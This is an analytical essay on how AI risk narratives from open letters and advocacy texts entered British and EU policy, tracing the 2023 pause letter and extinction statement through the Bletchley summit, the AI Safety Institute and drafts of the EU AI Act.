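# How AI risk narratives move from advocacy into law and policy

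## From an advocacy text to a rule: the steps and how to test for influence

AI risk narratives are stories about what could go wrong with artificial intelligence, including what is at stake, who or what causes the harm, and what people should do about it. Researchers, companies, campaign groups and families tell these stories in advocacy texts, which are letters, manifestos, books, reports and posts meant to influence opinion or policy. Some of the language later appears in speeches, hearings, executive orders and statutes in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Shared phrases alone are not enough to show that the stories produced the rules.

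### Narratives and frames

Political scientists define policy narratives more exactly. In *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022) divide a policy narrative into a setting, characters, a plot and a moral. The characters are typically victims, villains and heroes, and the moral is typically a policy solution or a call to action. However, a text needs only one character and some reference to a policy issue to count as a policy narrative.

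A frame is smaller than a narrative. It is the aspect of an issue that a speaker puts first, such as safety, fairness, children or national rivalry. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, explained it as selection and salience: a speaker picks out part of a situation and makes it more noticeable, which favours one definition of the problem, one cause, one moral judgement or one remedy over the alternatives. What the speaker leaves out can matter as much. A single frame can also serve different narratives. "Safety" suits both a story about machines that escape human control and one about a chatbot that harms a teenager. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because what people take from a text depends partly on what they already believe. This applies to legislators as well as newspaper readers.

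Officials hear four narratives about AI risk. In the narrative of extinction and loss of control, developers build systems that exceed human abilities and pursue their own goals, until people can no longer direct, correct or stop them. The risk is existential, meaning it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the catastrophic misuse narrative, a person uses a model to cause harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon, and the result is mass death or very large damage rather than extinction. The present-harms narrative concerns systems already in use, such as software that produces discriminatory decisions or chatbots that injure children. In the technological race narrative, the danger is falling behind a rival country, and regulators are often blamed for slowing developers down.

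*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three such camps by reading one manifesto-style text from each: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for existential risk; the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for the accelerationists, who want AI development freed from restraints; and the Distributed AI Research Institute's research philosophy for the critics of present harms. The paper argues that all three camps treat the technology's path as more or less fixed, and that this narrows the choices policymakers think they have. One text per camp is limited evidence, and it shows only what advocates wrote. Whether those texts influenced what governments did remains an open question.

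### The two letters of 2023

Two open letters from the spring of 2023 are an obvious candidate source for much of the later official language about extreme risk. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it.

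Among the first 1,100 or so names, Fortune (2023) highlighted Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also named the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang. The count eventually reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable because someone shared the embargoed text on social media and others maliciously added names before the institute tightened its checks.

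The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that outside auditors would check. They also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". In its FAQs the institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation. The same idea underlies compute thresholds, which are amounts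 of training computation above which legal duties apply. The institute also responded to the race narrative, asserting that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu also signed. No leaders from Meta had signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

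The center's sentence does not mention a law, an agency or a pause. Its stated purpose was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared that concern. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement from the same day, described this hope in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

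The difference in form affects what would count as success. Of the narrative elements that Jones and colleagues use, the extinction sentence has a victim and a minimal moral but no villain or plot, so an official can agree with it and attach almost any remedy. The pause letter asked for a specific action, so it could clearly fail. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points out that none of the executives who called for the moratorium kept to it.

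### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account of how a concern becomes a candidate for legislation is the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon set out in a 1984 book. Officials can give serious attention to only a few problems at a time, and the policy agenda is the short list of those problems. Kingdon explains how problems get onto the agenda through three largely independent processes.

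In the problem stream, people compete to get a condition recognised as a problem that government should fix. In the policy stream, analysts, officials and advocates develop proposals, which may happen long before anyone asks for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and a policy window opens briefly. A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible occurrence such as an accident, can help open one. Policy entrepreneurs are the people or groups who invest time, money or reputation to attach a proposal to a problem.

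Kingdon built on the older "garbage can" model, which describes organisations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). In this model, a remedy can exist before anyone notices the danger it is meant to address, the reverse of the usual picture. An official with a finished bill and no urgent reason to pass it has good reason to adopt a new warning. An advocate's story may therefore become the justification for something already under way.

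Signé also distinguishes policy entrepreneurs from "problem brokers", who press for recognition of a problem without proposing solutions. The Center for AI Safety was close to a pure problem broker in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute had tried to supply both the problem and a set of solutions.

Later researchers have qualified Kingdon's scheme in two ways that matter for AI. First, Signé credits Thomas Birkland with the finding that whether a focusing event opens a window depends on conditions such as clear causes, existing public interest and organised groups ready to mobilise. Second, adoption is a separate step from reaching the agenda. Nicole Herweg and colleagues distinguish a first joining of the streams, which produces a proposal, from a second, in which politicians bargain over whether to pass it. Camilla Øvald revised this account, arguing that the first joining may produce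 only a commitment to do something, and that new participants can then change both the proposal and the understanding of the problem.

One weakness of the framework is how easily it fits. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complained that most scholars apply it superficially. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the core texts, but after screening kept only the 334 that applied the theory. With hindsight, it is easy to find three streams behind a law that passed. Bills that failed are a better check, since the same streams often seem to have been present in those cases too.

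### Six steps, and what falls away

Between an advocacy text and a working rule lie six steps, and a narrative can lose something at each.

1. Public attention. Editors and social media users pass on the most striking line. Fortune and Computing both put the pause in their headlines and left out the regulators, audits and liability. Attention is also selective by topic. Signé reports a 2024 finding by the political scientist Daniel Schiff that public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress when the subject was economics, but not when it was ethics.

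2. Official speech or testimony. A minister or a witness repeats the danger. The remedy is the easiest part to drop, because quoting a warning commits the speaker to very little.

3. A place on the agenda. A committee, an agency or a summit takes the matter up. The venue, meaning the body that decides, tends to recast the problem to fit its own powers: a security agency will look for weapons and a consumer regulator for defective products. Whatever lies outside the remit gets lost. Advocates know this, and shop for sympathetic venues.

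4. A draft. Someone now has to turn the story into definitions, numbers and duties. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government curated between 2016 and 2020. Ethics was everywhere in the general statements and often absent from the specific proposals. Schiff's tentative explanation is that privacy, say, seemed to have technical fixes, while inequality had none that fitted American policy values.

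5. Binding text. Party numbers, vetoes and coalition-building decide this stage. An amendment can narrow the scope or delete a liability clause, and a veto takes the whole thing.

6. Enforcement. A law can wait for standards, staff or a start date. A later government can repeal it, or displace it through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

The steps do not follow a fixed sequence. A president can go from a speech to an executive order without a legislative draft, and legislators can reopen a statute and put it back on the agenda.

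### Testing for influence

Researchers who study lobbying have worked on the same problem for decades. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews their methods. The most common is process tracing, which tries to reconstruct each link between a cause and an outcome. Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's study of how the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, influenced the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles argued that the group had influence because it had access to key decision-makers, its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and its activity coincided with theirs. Dür adds that a researcher must weigh rival explanations before crediting the group with an independent effect. Cowles's three kinds of evidence and this check for rival explanations give four tests for an AI narrative.

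The timing test is whether the advocacy text came before the official step and whether the officials' position changed afterwards. The text cannot have caused a proposal that predates it, although it might have led to later amendments.

A textual trace is wording, a definition or a number in an official text that someone can follow back to an earlier advocacy or research text. The more unusual the shared material, the stronger the evidence of copying. If a bill has the same odd definition as a think tank's model law, copying is likely, but a mere mention of audits has dozens of other possible explanations. Even a specific idea may have several sources. The pause letter quotes an OpenAI statement about limiting the growth of computation used for new models, and in its FAQs the institute treats training computation as a measure that most researchers already accepted. A compute threshold in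 a later law could therefore come from the letter, from OpenAI or from ordinary practice in the field.

Documented access means records of contact between advocates and the people who wrote the rule, such as meeting minutes, submitted drafts and witness lists. Outsiders can sometimes get these through a records request. AsktheEU's *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI* (2023) led the European Commission to release a brief, correspondence and minutes, with redactions. If no record exists, the result is ambiguous, because researchers who find no evidence of a closed-door meeting may, as Dür puts it, take the absence of proof as proof of absence. Participants' claims are also weak evidence, since groups have reason to exaggerate their impact and officials have reason to deny it. When the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQs that UNESCO was using its letter to press governments,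 the claim still needed checking.

The counterfactual test, whether the rule would probably have existed anyway, is the hardest of the four and usually the decisive one. Nobody can know for certain what would have happened in 2023 without the letters, but an observer can look at earlier drafts, promises officials had already made, and what comparable governments did without the same campaign.

Similar wording alone proves little, because it can arise without the advocacy text influencing the rule. Officials may quote a text to justify a decision they have already made. Advocates may adopt official vocabulary to get a hearing. Both may also be reacting to the same event. ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed letter-writers and legislators within the same few months, and such new capabilities would have put AI before parliaments even without a letter. A scandal or a death can have the same effect.

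Interests are another strong rival explanation in this field. Signé describes research by Shaleen Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can work on problems, proposals and politics all at once. A company may publicly endorse a frightening story and privately want something else. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. It reports that OpenAI had sought to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman toured world capitals calling for global regulation. Companies may also get what they want without lobbying for it. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react before it proposes anything. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders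 in eight European polities to examine how far groups reach their goals with little or no lobbying. An outcome that matches a group's wishes is therefore weak evidence that the group's arguments worked.

An organisation that gets nothing it asked for may still have prevented something worse, if a stronger opponent was pushing the other way. A stalled bill therefore does not prove that its supporters' narrative had no effect.

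### The extinction sentence in Strasbourg

The European Commission proposes EU legislation. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence word for word in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She described it as a recent warning from hundreds of developers, academics and experts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI, cite the speech in arguing that the catastrophic narrative is already "materializing in policy decisions".

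Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*, then made more ordinary proposals, grouped under guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. Guardrails meant adopting the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as soon as possible. For governance, she wanted a global panel on the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. To guide innovation, she announced access to Europe's supercomputers for AI start-ups and praised companies' voluntary commitments.

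Von der Leyen's speech passes the timing test because it came fifteen weeks after the statement. Its vocabulary was also new, since Kayser-Bril notes that Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The AI Act fails the test because the Commission proposed it in April 2021, nearly two years before the pause letter. Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that Parliament and the member states were already negotiating the final text when von der Leyen spoke, with the next round due on 2 October.

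The textual link to the speech is very clear, since von der Leyen quoted the whole sentence and said whose warning it was. Her three proposals, however, do not mention extinction, and she did not ask for a pause. Her first heading, guardrails, does match a word in the May press release, where Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had said that it was not too early "to put guardrails in place". But the word is common in technology policy, and she used it for a bill that was already two years old.

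News reports document some access. According to Reuters' *EU's von der Leyen to meet OpenAI CEO Altman on Thursday* (2023), a Commission spokesperson announced the meeting on 30 May, the day the center released its statement with Altman's name on it. The two met within days, and Goyal (2023), in *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'*, relayed von der Leyen's post about the meeting, in which she wrote that "we must mitigate risks and build trust". Altman had also said the week before that OpenAI might consider leaving Europe if it could not comply with the coming rules. He could have spent the meeting on extinction, the cost of compliance, or both, and a photograph and a friendly post do not show which.

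The counterfactual test is the plainest of the four. In the same speech, von der Leyen reminded Parliament that she had promised in her political guidelines to set out a legislative approach to AI within her first hundred days. The AI Act would have existed without either letter. The supercomputer scheme was industrial policy and did not depend on a warning about extinction. The letters' influence on the global panel is harder to judge, but neither letter mentions such a panel, and her stated model for it came from climate science. In Kingdon's terms, she took a solution already in the policy stream and attached it to a newly prominent problem.

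Kayser-Bril draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same speech. He argues that the AI industry used talk of extinction to divert attention from discrimination and deepfakes, and that von der Leyen's quotation, followed within seconds by praise for voluntary rules, shows the tactic worked. Perrigo's documents support the point that the companies had an interest in such an outcome. But Kayser-Bril's claim also requires a link between the narrative and a decision, which the speech alone doesn't establish.

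The speech shows only that the extinction narrative reached the second of the six steps, official speech. That was still a significant result for the Center for AI Safety, which had said it wanted open discussion. Testing whether the narrative also influenced the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, which negotiators were still working out that autumn, would require comparing the successive drafts.

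## Britain: extinction warnings, a summit and an institute without a statute

Britain was not negotiating an equivalent of the AI Act in 2023, and its Conservative government did not want one. On 29 March, a week after the pause letter, the science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented a white paper setting out the government's plans, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). In it she wrote that "initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation", because rushing into it could burden businesses. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five broad principles, including fairness and transparency, within their own fields. The principles would have no legal force at first. Ministers expected later to give regulators a legal duty to take account of them, but only if experience showed a need.

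The white paper's examples of risk were mostly everyday ones, such as deepfake pornography, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, a biased tool for assessing loan applicants, and household devices that record conversations. In a box about a proposed central unit for monitoring risks across the economy, the government gave existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any task a person can, as an example of "high impact but low probability" risks. In the same box, it said that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk".

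### An essay and a meeting in Downing Street

Two weeks later, in the Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the investor Ian Hogarth (2023) instead warned of a superintelligent computer that could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He held a small stake in Anthropic, had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and had signed the pause letter.

Unlike the one-sentence extinction statement, Hogarth's essay is a complete narrative. Its villains, or near-villains, are a few companies racing each other without oversight, and it proposes many remedies. Hogarth wanted legislators to question AI leaders under oath and governments to control access to the most advanced chips before the end of 2023. He imagined "The Island", a sealed and secure site that would be the only legal place to try to build God-like AI. He also wanted to turn the leading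 companies into something like Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory. The essay also describes present harms as a second path to disaster and includes the objection from Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute that existential danger was "hype". Hogarth thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments pay attention.

On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed such a threat. A contributor to the media law blog Inforrm wrote that such claims seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He also appointed Hogarth to chair a government taskforce on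 the most capable models. Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The warnings probably changed the taskforce's emphasis and leadership, but they did not create it. Ministers had announced it in March, before the essay appeared, largely to build British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The extinction statement cannot have prompted the Downing Street meeting either, because the meeting took place six days before the statement's release. Three of the statement's most prominent signatories had already discussed the danger with Sunak in person. The narrative is more likely to have produced the decision to hold a summit, since the white paper contained no plan for one.

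### The white paper and the declaration compared

Sunak quoted the extinction statement when he announced an AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October. He told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The summit opened six days later at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

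In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union affirmed in November that "particular safety risks" arise from the capabilities of models at the frontier. This was the biggest difference from the March white paper, in which ministers had wanted to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", so that the same model would raise separate questions when writing a summary and when giving medical advice. The signatories said that developers of unusually powerful systems therefore had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. In the white paper, ministers had declined to change who was liable for what, and warned that too much responsibility for foundation model developers would hamper innovation.

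The signatories also described the risk in more severe terms. It had been a low-probability item on a monitoring list, and they now wrote of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". These phrases cover both the misuse narrative and a mild form of the loss-of-control narrative.

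The declaration does not mention extinction, the Island, the Cern-like laboratory, hearings under oath or controls on chips. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be transparent, but they accept no duty that a court could enforce. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. With that phrase, which dates from March, British officials had put their government's existing policy into the declaration alongside the new warning.

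Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and belong to the movement most worried about extinction, noticed the gap. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on their forum, one contributor graded the wording "maybe B+". The contributor noted that it didn't go as far as mentioning AI takeover or the death of everyone, but was impressed by the number and importance of the countries. Having so many countries probably limited how strong the wording could be, since every government that joined had to accept it.

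On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments and institutions besides Britain; China is not among them. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The AI Safety Institute took over from the Taskforce and began work the same day, with Hogarth as chair. The government's later response to the consultation on its white paper, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, describes the institute as the first government-backed organisation of its kind.

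### Crisis, access and speed

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, offers an explanation of the change. Cheung analysed British policy with methods that treat ideas, as well as interests, as possible influences on governments. Cheung concludes that policymakers saw the release of powerful generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 as a crisis, that the crisis was framed as a threat to humanity, and that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response. Cheung also argues that whoever defines the problem AI poses has "digital agenda-setting power", which is separate from the power of building or selling the technology.

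The change in wording between March and November fits this account well. But an analysis that starts from ideas has trouble ruling out other causes, and there are plausible ones here. Ministers had already written in the white paper that they wanted Britain to lead the international conversation on AI governance, so they had a reason to hold a summit even without the extinction warnings. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, progress at companies such as DeepMind prompted worries about catastrophic risk in Britain from around 2012, while regulatory discussion stayed on bias and discrimination. This suggests that the idea of catastrophic risk was not enough by itself to change policy. ChatGPT and executives' access to the prime minister were new in 2023. One country's change of course cannot show how much each factor contributed.

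"Shifted" also needs some care. The government added a programme on frontier safety to its light-touch policy, and kept the policy.

The reason is partly that Sunak, as prime minister, could invite other leaders, appoint a chair and direct money to a team inside a department without putting a bill before Parliament. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in the same week as the summit, similarly bypassed Congress. In the six steps from advocacy to enforcement, the British narrative went from official speech to a working organisation without a draft law or a vote. Only a handful of people had to be persuaded, and opponents had no committee stage at which to amend anything. But the institute therefore got no legal powers, so it could test a company's model before release only if the company agreed.

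### Whose agenda it was

Critics objected to this kind of access. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics told Sunak in an open letter that the event was a missed opportunity and that he had shut out the workers and communities AI affects most. Others complained that advisers with links to effective altruism, or to the companies, had set the agenda. Hogarth's stake in Anthropic was an obvious target, although he had disclosed it in the essay and the government said he had agreed to sell his holdings in companies building foundation models.

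Critics can also point to what AI executives did later. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that within fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was essential, Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision. In Britain, according to the New Statesman, Hassabis presented AI to the cabinet of Keir Starmer, Sunak's Labour successor, as a solution for government rather than a problem. A person can sincerely believe that AI is both dangerous and useful to government, but Hassabis's access to government outlasted the warning he had discussed with Sunak.

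Ministers had ruled out early legislation in the March white paper, before the Downing Street meeting and Hogarth's essay. This weakens the critics' stronger claim, that the companies used talk of extinction to escape a British law. The companies may have preferred voluntary testing, but they did not need to warn of extinction to get it. The evidence better supports a narrower complaint, that the government devoted attention and money to frontier risks through the summit and the institute, while offering people facing biased decisions only principles without legal force.

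Defenders of the institute reply that it gave the state knowledge it had lacked. Hogarth had complained in his essay that only private companies could examine the most powerful models in their raw form, with no oversight by governments or academics. Three years on, in the *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute an "internationally recognised centre of expertise" in testing and evaluation. They added that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The institute's expertise is therefore evidence against the charge that the summit produced only words, but it does not settle who chose the risks that the experts would study.

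### A new name, then a new warning

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. A year and a half later, according to the Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, ministers had proposed no bill, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats these decisions as a sharp turn away from safety towards American priorities, and describes the institute as now concerned only with security. That overstates the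 change, because the institute's directors were warning about loss of control in 2026. The narrative about present harms lost more influence than the one about loss of control. Because no statute fixed the institute's purpose, ministers could narrow it without Parliament's approval.

Two parliamentary committees called in 2026 for the AI legislation Britain still lacked, but they argued for it differently. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for duties that rise with the level of risk, bans on some uses, prior approval for some high-risk systems, and a single regulator with power to punish. The committee argued mainly from present harms. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), cited sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately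 affect Black and minority ethnic people. The business committee, which reported on 18 November, started from economic growth, arguing that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. It listed ten gaps in British safety rules, including legal access to models, mandatory incident reporting and the power to halt a deployment.

Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, chose to seek an international agreement first. In September he had announced that AI would top the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The proposal took shape over three days at the end of November. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday, received a letter from the AI Security Institute on Sunday,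 and told a committee of senior MPs on Monday that humans must always stay in control of AI.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his "Manchester Compact". It has four parts:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
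- AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs himself.

His language went well beyond Bletchley's "issues of control". He warned of "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems build their successors without human direction, a process called recursive self-improvement. In 2023 the warning had come to Downing Street from executives, an investor and a campaign, but in 2026 much of it came from inside the state, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023. Burnham read out the directors' conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which they called highly uncertain, according to the transcript published by the business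 committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it, which he had done in response to the 2023 warning.

Burnham was responding to more than the institute. He told MPs that some people in the laboratories had asked for intervention, and he pointed to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had enabled. Byrne told him that the four principles echoed the business committee's report. The timing and the overlap on independent checks and incident reporting make some influence plausible. But the principles omit the power to halt a deployment, the liability and the whistleblower protection that the MPs had wanted.

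Asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One practical argument for that order is that most of the leading developers, as the business committee noted, have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's legal reach. But the G20 leaders will not meet to agree the compact until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. His government has set no date for a bill. In its reply to the human rights committee, which Business Quarter dates to 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, as Donelan had in March 2023. But in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, rights groups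 complained that they had still seen no reply.

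## The EU AI Act: how systemic risk entered a draft law

The European Union, unlike Britain, was already negotiating a bill when the warnings of 2023 appeared. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law that sorted AI systems by use. A few uses would be illegal, and anyone selling a system for a "high-risk" purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, would first have to meet a list of requirements. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that this scheme relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose". A language model that can draft letters, sort job applications and write code has no single purpose. The proposal contained no rules for such models and did not mention general-purpose AI, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

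Legislators added those rules draft by draft over the next two and a half years, so the drafts show which changes came before the open letters and which came after.

### Exempt, then covered

In late 2021, Slovenia held the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Its *Presidency compromise text* (Council of the EU, 2021) introduced an article on general-purpose AI systems that in effect exempted them. Such systems had no intended purpose in the Act's sense, so the rules would apply only once someone put one to a regulated use.

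The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a position paper published ten months before the pause letter, argued that the Act should cover general purpose AI systems. The institute wanted developers to meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database and pass an independent check before sale. Citing ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, it argued that exempting developers would shift the whole burden of compliance onto the businesses using their systems, many of them small. It gave examples of anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data and a chatbot that had told a person to commit suicide. These reasons differed from those in the pause letter, and the paper did not mention extinction or loss of control. Its arguments suited the officials reading it, who were writing rules for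 products and markets.

The institute defined general-purpose systems by a list of functions, from image and speech recognition to translation, that Slovenia had already used in November 2021. It borrowed this official vocabulary to get a hearing. The Council later used nearly the same list in its own position, but because the list was already in official use, the shared wording doesn't show whether the institute influenced the Council.

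The Council adopted its position in December 2022, unanimously, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic study of the Act. By then, governments had reversed Slovenia's exemption. Under a new Article 4b, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, and the Commission would adapt the details later. ChatGPT came out only six days before the Council adopted its position, too late to explain the reversal, and the letters of 2023 came later still. The Future of Life Institute's lobbying came early enough to have influenced the Council, but ALLAI and several governments were pressing similar points. No public record shows whose argument persuaded the Council.

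The companies were already resisting. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, later obtained by TIME, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

### Foundation models and the revolt of three governments

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied to the pause letter with an open letter of their own. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements, but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention and promised rules tailored to foundation models. Parliament's committees approved such rules in May, and the full Parliament did so in June.

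Parliament's Article 28b would have applied to every foundation model, regardless of size. Before release, developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Extinction was not on the list, and the committee voted nearly three weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. The pause letter probably helped members who wanted such rules, but it did not give them the idea. Parliamentary committees had been suggesting amendments on general-purpose systems since at least the spring of 2022, and by 2023 members could also see ChatGPT for themselves.

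At the end of June, more than 150 European executives, from firms including Siemens and Renault, complained in a letter that Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. The final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, known as trilogues, had been moving towards a tiered system with stricter duties for more powerful models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes how France, Germany and Italy turned against this plan in November under pressure from their own AI companies.

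In a paper obtained by Euractiv (2023), the three governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Developers would still have had to publish model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do. The governments argued that the inherent risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" (TechInformed, citing Reuters). British ministers had made almost the same distinction in their March white paper.

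The best-known company behind the objection was Mistral, a French start-up that had hired Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser. Aleph Alpha lobbied in Germany. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions that would help Mistral and other open-source developers, and that large technology companies and LAION, a German non-profit that promotes open-source AI, also lobbied. But on 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure.

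Industry had far more access to the Commission than civil society did. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone had ten. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, cites these figures to argue for more advocacy. They measure only access, since the count covers every subject within AI and leaves out Parliament and the national governments, where Mistral's lobbying was most effective.

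### Eleven days of drafting

On 28 November Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) merged the Council's Article 4b with Parliament's Article 28b and kept the tiers. The upper tier consisted of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Spain reassured the governments that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations".

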